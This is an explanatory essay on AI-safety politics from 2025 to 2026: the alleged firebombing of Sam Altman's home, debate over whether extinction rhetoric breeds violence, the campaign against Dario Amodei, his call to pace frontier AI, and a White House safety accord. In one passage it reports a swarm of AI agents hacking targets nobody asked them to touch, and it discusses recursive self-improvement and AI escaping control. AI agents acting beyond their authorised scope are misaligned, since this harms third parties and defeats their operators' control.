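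None of these four demands justifies the label "anti-AI". PauseAI's comes closest, because the leading companies' main business is to train more powerful models, and they can reasonably regard a group that wants to prevent this as an opponent. But according to the group's website, most of its members consider themselves techno-optimists. That description may be flattering, but it is at least compatible with a treaty that covers only the largest models. In his essay for Time, even Yudkowsky, who according to Rumage wants to shut down AI development altogether, considered an exception for AI trained only to solve problems in biology.

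The label best fits Stop AI, which wants a permanent ban on AGI. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded it in 2024 after quarrelling with PauseAI over their wish to use illegal civil disobedience. Holly Elmore, who runs the separate organisation PauseAI US, told Goldman, "I kicked them out." In November 2025 Kirchner allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He then disappeared. Callers told the police that he had threatened to murder people at OpenAI, and the company told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place. Stop AI also tried to warn the AI companies, according to a public statement in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Kirchner was still missing in April 2026.

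### The firebomb and the prosecution

The most detailed account of the attack on Altman's home is an FBI agent's affidavit, Villalobos (2026), in *Criminal Complaint*, which sets out the government's allegations, not a court's findings. According to the affidavit, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses that Altman owned in San Francisco at 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate. At about 5 a.m. he reached OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair, and told security staff he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there with incendiary devices, a lighter and a jug of kerosene. Nobody was hurt.

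He was also carrying a document in three parts, and he appears to have emailed a similar version to people at his former college that day. In the first part, "Your Last Warning", he wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and listed the names and addresses of apparent AI executives, board members and investors. He wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, "I must lead by example". The second part was about "our impending extinction". The third was a letter telling Altman that if he lived, he should take it as a divine sign to redeem himself. AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026) reports that court filings describe his writings as expressing hatred of AI. If that is accurate, "anti-AI" is a fair description of him.

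Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries 5 to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a category that includes firebombs. In the US Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the US attorney said he would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy or coerce officials. *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026), an AP report carried by Newsmax, quotes the US attorney calling the attack domestic terrorism without that condition.

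California prosecutors brought eight further charges, including the attempted murders of Altman and a security guard. Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty on 5 May. Later that month a judge refused to release him, calling it extraordinary to throw a firebomb at someone's house, "no matter how incompetently". Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home will remain detained* reports that prosecutors described weeks of planning, and that Moreno-Gama's lawyer, Diamond Ward, said he had psychosis and had started seeing a psychiatrist in February.

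In June, police were looking for a young woman who had asked Moreno-Gama's hotel for a late checkout on his behalf and who they thought might have helped him, according to Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*. On 8 July a judge set 19 August for the preliminary hearing, at which a court decides whether the evidence justifies a trial. Moreno-Gama has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which is treatment instead of prosecution, but Ward said the defence was not pursuing it for now, ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears in court* (2026) reports. Moreno-Gama also still faced the federal charges.

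### His messages on the forums

Moreno-Gama joined PauseAI's Discord server about two years before the attack. He used the name "Butlerian Jihadist", after the crusade against thinking machines in the novel *Dune*. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'* quotes him describing the path of AI as "a race to the grave". In December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act."

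PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that the suspect posted 34 messages and that none contained an explicit call to violence, though moderators had found one ambiguous and warned him. He held no role in the group, joined no campaigns and attended no events. PauseAI condemned the attack "unequivocally" and banned him. It also disclosed that a moderator had begun deleting his messages as part of the ban, but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them.

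He had also tried Stop AI's forum. The group says he introduced himself, asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" and stopped posting after he got a firm yes. In an online exchange with the hosts of the podcast The Last Invention, he talked of "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of murdering the head of a health insurer (CNN's Duffy, in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly of the anti-AI movement*).

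### Who blamed safety advocates

Two days after the attack, Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser and a former partner at Andreessen's firm, wrote on X, "The doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite." San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, asked the country to reflect on "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI but did not name a side, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). In the headline of *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026), Fortune called the suspect an "AI doomer", a term that journalists also use for Bengio and Hinton.

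Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the AI Panic blogger, made the fullest case against the groups. She told Goldman that prominent doomers keep predicting imminent extinction, so nobody should be surprised if one of their listeners turns to "extreme action". She thought that young and anxious followers could become radical without anyone calling for violence, and asked how long "the people fueling AI panic" expected to avoid responsibility. She cited as an example a 2024 documentary in which Elmore holds a sign reading "Humanity can't survive smarter-than-human AI", but acknowledged that Elmore never advocates violence.

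OpenAI's staff disagreed in public. Chris Lehane, who runs its global policy, told the San Francisco Standard that some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at the company, replied that it hurt public discussion to "lump all AI critics together as 'doomers'". After reading Lehane's full remarks, Wolfe softened his objection, saying Lehane had accepted that people had legitimate reasons to question AI.

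Altman asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House Enters Not Guilty Plea* (2026) reports that he also suggested a critical profile of him in The New Yorker might have played a part in the attack. In the same post he wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified", which is closer to the view of the people Krishnan was accusing than to Krishnan's.

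Safety groups condemned the attack at once. Anthony Aguirre called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). PauseAI said that using the attack against the wider movement was "as opportunistic as it is wrong". PauseAI's later post *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* adds that such attacks are contrary to the group's aims and, more importantly, "morally wrong".

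Agustín Covarrubias helps to run Kairos, a non-profit that encourages people to work on the risks of advanced AI. He did not think it appropriate to blame the safety community, but he said people could misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme acts, so preventing radicalisation had to be "an active, ongoing effort".

### Whether talk of extinction leads to violence

The argument that Covarrubias partly accepts is serious. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, argues that people who expect the world to end soon will take greater risks and tolerate more extreme acts to prevent it, because ordinary moral rules seem not to apply. Transformer describes how a young man who believes that superintelligence will kill everyone might see burning down an executive's house as the lesser evil. His reasoning would fail even if he were right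 about superintelligence, since OpenAI would appoint another chief executive and its rivals would carry on, but someone in despair may not think that far.

Abrams supports the argument with earlier cases. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, sent bombs for nearly twenty years because he thought modern technology would lead to disaster. The leader of the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, came to see AI as a threat to humanity and embraced violence to stop it. The Islamic State and white-supremacist groups have also used visions of the end of the world to recruit and to excuse brutality.

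These cases show that apocalyptic belief and violence can go together, but Abrams chose them because the people in them were violent. She also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 percent of Americans said they were living in the end times. That is roughly a hundred million adults, and hardly any of them have attacked anyone. Expecting an apocalypse is therefore a very poor predictor of violence by itself. Something else has to be present, such as mental illness or a group that approves of killing. Kaczynski began his campaign in 1978, long before any movement warned of extinction from AI.

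Moreno-Gama's case is hard to interpret for the same reason. He wrote about extinction and his lawyer says he was psychotic, and both may have contributed to the attack. A psychotic person can take his fears from what he has been reading, so warnings about extinction could have given him a target without making him dangerous.

The British experiment on messages about AI does not support Abrams, because warnings of extinction were the least effective at persuading people to act. But the experiment measured lawful action by ordinary adults, and average results cannot show how a message affects one reader in a million. A study that followed members of AI forums over several years might show more, though attacks are so rare that researchers would probably have to measure approval of violence instead.

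Much of Abrams' criticism concerns company executives. Altman told a Senate hearing that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", and Musk has called AI a "fundamental existential risk". In 2026, Anthropic warned of "humans losing control over AI systems" when it called for slower development. Abrams thinks companies must be open about such risks but should present them soberly.

People who want faster progress also use apocalyptic language. The investor Peter Thiel gave lectures in 2025 about Armageddon and a Luddite Antichrist, and Andreessen called delay "a form of murder". If saying that "everyone will die" might inspire an attack on an AI executive, then calling delay murder might inspire one on a regulator.

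### Talk of inevitability

Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reports a competing explanation, that describing AI as inevitable and disruptive can create a sense of desperation. Someone who hears that AI will take their job and that nobody can do anything about it has no reason to write to their senator. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, similarly told Goldman that the Luddites turned to violence after nobody listened to them. This fits the Nottinghamshire knitters, who had tried to negotiate first.

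PauseAI defends its existence by arguing that without organised, peaceful movements there would be "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone". Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said after the attack that nonviolent organising mattered all the more because it would "give people something other than violence to do".

Some of the public reaction supports this explanation. According to Transformer, people who knew the AI world were quick to condemn the firebombing, while many outside it seemed delighted, and one Instagram user asked where to contribute to a bail fund. The comparisons with Mangione suggest that these people were more angry at powerful executives than afraid of superintelligence. People can also be furious about data centres without expecting human extinction. Three days before the attack on Altman's home, someone reportedly fired shots into the home of Ron Gibson,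 an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre, and left a note reading "No data centers". The police had not announced a suspect or a motive. A research group at Princeton University has counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI or data centres.

But Moreno-Gama is an awkward example for PauseAI. He had a peaceful outlet for two years, and his lawyer says he had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures", yet prosecutors say he went to San Francisco to kill someone. The evidence for desperation as a cause is no stronger than the evidence for apocalyptic language. Both explanations could also be true, since a person can believe both that AI will kill everyone and that no lawful protest will stop it.

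### Tone and association

People who warn of extinction are responsible for how they do it. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent but writes as if it were certain misleads readers and may terrify some of them needlessly. Weiss-Blatt's objection to Elmore's sign is fair in this respect, because the sign presents as fact a claim that experts dispute. A person who sincerely thinks extinction is likely cannot honestly say much less, as Russell and Tegmark argued against ITIF. But she can say plainly that violence is wrong and exclude people who disagree.

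PauseAI's rules forbid violence. Its moderators warned Moreno-Gama over a single ambiguous message, and Elmore had expelled people who wanted to break the law even without hurting anyone. Stop AI says it removed both of its founders in 2025 after "provocative statements regarding violence".

Online commentators linked PauseAI to the attack by calling Moreno-Gama a "PauseAI activist" because he had posted on a server that anyone can join. Lubrano warned against confusing groups that want regulation or a pause with groups that want to destroy technology by force. Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, feared that further attacks would discredit an overwhelmingly peaceful movement. The sociologist Doug McAdam of Stanford told Duffy that a violent fringe often has the opposite effect, because it can make moderates look more credible. If he is right, PauseAI could benefit from the attack,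 which it condemned, but it would not be responsible for the attack as a result.

Krishnan accused "the doomers" as a group of having "helped incite" the attack. In American law, incitement is speech that is intended to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so, and he cited no such speech by anyone. He may have meant only that frightening people about AI has consequences. But if warning the public that AI could cause human extinction counts as helping to incite the attack, then Altman helped incite it too, because he signed the extinction statement in 2023.

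## The campaign against Dario Amodei, 2025 to 2026

Krishnan blamed "the doomers" for the attack on Altman's home without naming any of them. By September 2026, other allies of President Trump had singled out Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic makes the Claude models, as an enemy of AI. The accusation was strange because he had led the GPT-3 project at OpenAI, and by 2026 Anthropic was beating OpenAI. But one part of the charge, which was false in 2025, had become true a year later because he had changed his mind about how fast AI should advance.

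### Huang, Sacks and the charges of 2025

In May 2025 Amodei predicted that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. David Sacks, an investor who was then the White House's "AI czar", discussed the prediction on All-In, a podcast he co-hosts. He accepted that widespread job loss and a superintelligence beyond human control were "legitimate things to worry about". But he thought Anthropic habitually publicised "the most sensationalist version" of such concerns without evidence, and he suspected an agenda, according to Freedom Bunker's admiring account, *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

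It is reasonable to ask a forecaster for evidence, and Sacks had a point about jobs. Ma (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* that by August 2026 Amodei was calling AI a multiplier of output rather than a destroyer of jobs. Altman had changed his message similarly. Both men's companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so investors may have influenced the change as much as evidence did.

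In June 2025, Jensen Huang told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. He claimed Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, and argued that anyone who wanted to develop AI safely should do it in the open.

Amodei answered on 30 July, on Alex Kantrowitz's Big Technology podcast. He called the idea that he wanted to control the whole industry "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard". He also said, "I get very angry when people call me a doomer," and mimicked them saying, "This guy's a doomer. He wants to slow things down." Lichtenberg (2025) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* that he explained his anger by his father's death in 2006 from an illness whose cure rate rose from 50 percent to roughly 95 percent three or four years later. Andreessen had argued that people die because of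 delay, and Amodei was describing such a death in his own family, so the benefits claim plainly does not fit him.

The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure* quotes Amodei on doomers who think they can prove that nobody can make AI safe. He called their arguments "gobbledegook" and was equally scornful of business leaders with "20 trillion dollars of capital" who treat every safety concern as an attempt to control the industry.

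Nvidia responded that "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source" would stifle innovation and make AI less safe. Anthropic said that Amodei had never claimed that only his company could build safe AI, and that the national transparency standard he wanted would apply to Anthropic too. Both companies had money at stake. Anthropic supported export controls on the advanced chips Nvidia wanted to sell to China, and free open models compete with Anthropic's paid ones.

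In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who ran its policy work, published a speech titled "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". He compared people who work on AI to a child who turns on the bedroom light and finds that the shapes in the dark are real creatures. Sacks responded by accusing Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was harming startups. Clark called the attack perplexing and replied that working with startups had changed Anthropic's views on regulation and that the company wanted a federal standard. A week later Amodei pointed out that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had endorsed, exempted smaller companies. Its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

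That answers the charge about startups well, because a law that exempts small firms is a poor way to shut them out. The exemption does not rule out regulatory capture altogether, since a company might support a mild law in the hope of a stricter one later. Sacks had also implied that Clark's fear was a tactic, but he offered no evidence that Clark did not feel it.

Amodei then used the label himself. In his January 2026 essay on AI's dangers, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he told readers to "avoid doomerism", by which he meant believing that doom is inevitable and, more generally, thinking about AI's risks "in a quasi-religious way". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei was using the word as a slur against people more worried than he was, partly to avoid the same attack himself. Mowshowitz was right that a high estimate of the danger is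 not in itself religious, and if Amodei did hope to protect himself by using the word, it didn't work.

### Amodei's defence of August 2026

By the summer of 2026 Anthropic and the administration had fallen out. The Pentagon had tried to label the company a security risk, and the government had temporarily banned one of its more advanced models, according to Business Standard. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Amodei wanted governments to be able to intervene when a company deploys a system that poses significant risks.

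On 15 August Amodei defended his record in a long post on X, a site he seldom uses. Ma's summary of the post begins with his argument about regulatory capture. Amodei thought people were arguing over a false choice between regulation that concentrates power in a few companies and open models that spread it widely. He said that some institutions, such as courts, decentralise power, and that Anthropic had supported policies that slow the leading AI companies and give smaller rivals an advantage. He conceded that AI tends to concentrate power, but attributed this to scaling laws, the pattern by which models improve as developers spend more on building them. He argued that open models mostly shift power to whoever owns the most chips.

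Amodei also denied that he had been too gloomy. He pointed to essays in which he had given equal attention to benefits and risks, and complained that people on social media pick out his bleakest remarks to get clicks. This defense holds for the essays but is less convincing for his forecast on jobs, which was bleak in any context.

Amodei agreed that the public dislikes AI, but he blamed a decades-old "crisis of trust" in companies and governments. He thought people would dismiss an advertisement promising that AI will cure cancer. "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer," he wrote. In his view, by far the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises.

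In the same month, Sacks attacked the kind of regulator that Amodei supported, a body like FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Sacks said the self-regulation was a "fig leaf" for a new agency that would test and approve every model before release. He called it "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that China would win while American models waited for approval. His evidence was that the agencies that approve drugs and aircraft take years. How long an AI test would take depends on what the examiners have to check, so a trial run could settle this effect claim.

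### Coxon's resignation and the call to slow down

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people who make AI sincerely think it may kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added, "This is not a marketing stunt."

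Some of his former colleagues publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. He also said current models are not an extinction threat. LBC's *They're gambling with our lives* reports that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote in a personal capacity that the thread was very worth reading.

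Anthropic's critics suspected a stunt anyway. Dossier, a newsletter hostile to the safety movement, noted Coxon's "remarkably short stint" at the company and found it suspicious that Amodei did not condemn him. But the short stint is evidence against a stunt, because Coxon left after four months and employees' shares vest only after six. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* recounts that he left with no shares and told Axios he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. He may have wanted attention, but accusing Anthropic of gambling with people's lives seems an unlikely way to promote the company.

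He was somewhat milder in interviews. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that he worried about what the pressure to win would do later. He also suggested a temporary ban on improving what models can do, which is more than Amodei has asked for.

On Saturday 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He began with AI's benefits, saying he thought it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He mentioned his father again, and a cancer he himself had survived. Then he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models."

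Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked targets that nobody had asked them to touch. He accepted that the attack had done little damage, but he feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, similarly misaligned, could take over the whole internet.

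He proposed three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, the kind of access an employee has. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law would otherwise stand in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

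Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He said he had not supported the 2023 pause letter because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. He compared studying the alignment of those early models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from.

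Altman agreed the same weekend and promised that OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators too. He wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk posted "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public. This differs from Amodei's proposal, because a model withheld from the public can still help build the next one. Hassabis also supported Amodei, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

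### The President's posts and the memes

President Trump replied on 14 September in a series of posts. He wrote that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a hoax, and that there was "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centres" and only China was pleased about it. He suggested that the people who wanted guardrails had also warned about climate change, which he also called a hoax. In his view, the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also phoned Huang, who was being interviewed on stage at the All-In podcast's conference, and told him, "The robots will not be taking over."

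This repeats the association claim. Like Ng's "anti-AI coalition", it groups residents who fight data centres with companies that need them. Trump also included climate change, which is well established by evidence unrelated to anyone's opinion of AI.

A hoax is also a deliberate deception, so whether the word fits depends on what the speakers believe, not on whether they are right. Coxon gave up his shares, and Hubinger went against his employer's commercial interest by telling the public that its products might kill everyone. They could be badly wrong, but they evidently meant it. Trump claimed in the same posts that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, which is hard to reconcile with the view that AI needs no control.

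Trump and Vice President J. D. Vance gave opposite accounts of what AI companies stood to gain from regulation. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Vance found it odd that so many AI companies were begging the government to regulate them and said it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times offered a third explanation, that Amodei wanted to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly.

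By Tuesday 15 September the administration was publicly attacking effective altruism. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Its under secretary Emil Michael told Fox News that the movement and the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Sacks, who had left his post but still advised Trump, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. Two days later Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, wrote that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. Her headline, like the press's usual description of Leading the Future as "pro-AI", implies that the people being attacked are against AI.

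### The memo

In the week of 21 September a memo about effective altruism began to circulate among White House officials. Curi and Caputo obtained a copy for Axios, and their article, *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (2026), attributes it to an unnamed Trump political adviser. The adviser does not work for the White House, so the memo was not an official document.

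The adviser wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that it put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families", and possible machine minds over Americans. (Some effective altruists do worry about whether shrimp can suffer.) The memo also covers abortion, veganism and Sam Bankman-Fried, though it does not directly connect Amodei to any of these subjects. It lists him and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who built the movement's network, and calls their connections "the Anthropic knot".

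None of this bears on whether an AI system could escape control, because being wrong about shrimp doesn't make a person wrong about software. Sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's surrogates considered Amodei an easy foil before the midterm elections because of his politics and his focus on safety. One senior official recalled that the White House had advised against a meeting months earlier because "Dario's a little too weird" for the President.

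Anthropic had answered this charge before the memo. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology," and Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps write the principles Claude follows, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has told interviewers that he is not a member.

These statements deny membership in the effective altruism movement, but Amodei does have ties to it. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, was once Amodei's roommate and is married to his sister Daniela, and Bankman-Fried was an early investor in Anthropic, according to an AFP guide to the movement published in The Standard. The guide traces effective altruism to the philosopher Peter Singer, GiveWell's two founders and two philosophers at Oxford. Amodei appears in it as a friend and relative of people in the movement, not as one of its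 founders.

### Who was behind the backlash

Some of the hostility to Amodei came from ordinary users of X, and some from organisations with an interest in the outcome. Johnston (2026) tried to find out how much came from each. His study, *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, appeared in the newsletter Model Republic on 25 September.

Using AI tools, Tyler Johnston collected more than 10,000 tweets through keyword searches and identified dozens of accounts spreading criticism of AI safety advocates. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, including claims that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", that AI safety belongs to the "woke left", that METR is untrustworthy, and that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. All nine had been around for some time but became much more common after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay.

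Johnston found that much of the material came from a web of overlapping accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry or both. He named these:

- the White House itself
- Andreessen Horowitz
- Leading the Future, which Andreessen Horowitz helps to fund
- Innovation Council Action, another political group with links to the industry
- Alliance for the Future, which opposes regulation and does not disclose its donors
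- the All-In podcast

He concluded that the critics, who accuse safety advocates of running a paid influence campaign, fit their own accusation just as well.

The study usefully lists who was talking, but it cannot show how much of the backlash came from these accounts. Johnston looked for accounts that promoted the criticism and then asked who owned them, so the sample leaves out most of the less prominent people who might have shared the view. Keyword searches also miss posts that use other words and include some that use the keywords in another sense. The sudden rise is weak evidence of coordination, because Coxon's thread had 173 million views when Johnston wrote, and critics who had never spoken to one another would have responded to it in the same week.

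Johnston's categories also mix personal attacks, such as calling someone part of a doomer cult, with respectable policy arguments, such as the view that courts can already deal with harm from AI. He is not neutral either, since he founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for more oversight of AI companies. To his credit, he reported facts that weaken his case. Several active critics had no known ties to the industry, a few were on the left and dismissed the warnings as industry hype, and he accepted that many well-funded groups were promoting the warnings.

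### The critics' best case

The accusations about shrimp and hoaxes are easy to answer. The critics also made stronger accusations, about money, personal ties and who would gain from the rules.

Philanthropists linked to effective altruism have funded AI safety work for years. The largest, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was also an early investor in Anthropic. Scribner notes that Time found that Anthropic's first employees and backers had deep ties to the movement. If a safety researcher, the foundation that pays her and the company she praises all belong to one social circle, readers have good reason to look for a second opinion.

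This matters most for the embedded evaluators. Dossier complained that they "just happen to be likeminded members" of the same San Francisco circle. An inspector who shares friends and funders with the inspected company may be too gentle with it and harder on its rivals. This is a serious objection to the details of Amodei's first step, but not to having evaluators, since a law could require them to disclose their funding and let a public body choose them.

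The argument about market power was also stronger in 2026 than in 2025. In 2025 Anthropic wanted transparency rules, but in 2026 Amodei wanted limits on how fast the leading companies advance, which would favour whichever company was ahead. Dave Karpf, who favours regulation, made this point in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). He agreed with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race, had just had two profitable quarters in a row and was about to sell shares on the promise of a $30 trillion market. Karpf did not think Amodei or his industry should set the pace, even if Amodei's concern was genuine. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argued from the right that Anthropic needed AI to remain an effective oligopoly unless its revenue kept growing at a radical rate.

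A company can profit from a rule that its chief executive sincerely believes in, as Andreessen wrote of his Baptists and bootleggers. But anyone who makes the motive claim has to show that the profit explains the belief. Two facts count against that here. A speed limit would have helped keep Musk's company behind Anthropic and OpenAI, yet he said Amodei was right. And more than 1,000 employees of AI laboratories had endorsed pacing in July, two months before Amodei's essay, according to Johnston. Many of them presumably own shares that would be worth more if their employers moved faster.

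### Whether the label fits better after September 2026

In July 2025 Amodei was angry that anyone could say he wanted to slow AI development, but in September 2026 he asked the whole industry to slow down.

| Date | What Amodei said about speed | What rules he wanted |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Rejected the claim that he wanted to slow AI | A national transparency standard; export controls on chips |
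| August 2026 | Said Anthropic had supported policies that slow the leading companies | A regulator modelled on FINRA |
| September 2026 | Wanted slower gains in capability, without a halt | Embedded evaluators, then limits agreed between companies and between countries |
| November 2026 | Still rejected a pause, but delayed his own next model | A federal law with a speed limit on AI that builds AI |

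Sacks could say that he had seen this coming, and he said the proposed regulator was a repackaging of what Amodei had always wanted. That does not make his earlier description of Amodei accurate, because in 2025 Amodei was not asking American companies to slow down. Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind, both of which arose in the summer of 2026. A critic who doubts them has to argue that AI was not speeding up or that the Hugging Face attack did not matter.

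"Decel" now fits Amodei literally, at least for the most advanced models. Whether "doomer" fits depends on the definition. In September 2025 he put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25 percent, so he is a doomer if the word means someone who thinks a catastrophe is possible. He is not one under his own definition, because he believes good decisions can make the risk very small.

The label "anti-AI" fits Amodei no better than it did before. He wants to keep every AI system now on sale and to go on building better ones. Asking to slow down because of a risk is not opposing AI, even if he overestimates the risk. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* accurately describes his request as narrower than a moratorium. If anything, the facts support the opposite complaint. On 5 November a group cited in ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating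 AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) found that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. One could reasonably call that hypocrisy, or say that he was waiting for his rivals to slow down with him.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, fifteen days after the "hoax" posts, Trump signed an agreement on AI safety with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Amodei and Huang both signed. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the companies promised four layers of control:

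- internal controls that monitor what models can do during training and use, and that keep them from hacking other systems
- an internal team to check that those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

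Amodei got something close to his first step, although a visiting auditor is not the same as an evaluator with an employee's access. He did not get a slowdown. Trump gave up less than the companies did, but he signed a document whose signatories treat biological weapons and models that hack other systems as problems worth controlling, and Amodei had been warning about both. It is hard to see why raising these dangers on 12 September was anti-AI if signing an agreement about them on 29 September was not.

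### From the midterms to December

The midterm elections followed on 3 November. During the campaign many voters objected to new data centres and worried about jobs and their children's education, and Business Standard described Trump's refusal to address AI's risks as an opening for the Democrats. The vote did not test whether the attacks on Amodei had worked, because he was not on any ballot and someone who voted against a data centre may never have heard of him.

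Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The company raised $81.3 billion, the most in any initial public offering, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Evidently, neither the attacks nor Amodei's own warnings had deterred investors.

Eleven days later he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable", but that this stage was dangerous enough to require slowing down. He wanted a federal law that included risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the most advanced AI.

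The speed limit would require a company to study each new model for 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic had already adopted a 14-day version, with an exception for safety work. Amodei compared the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which is similar to a comparison Russell made in 2019.

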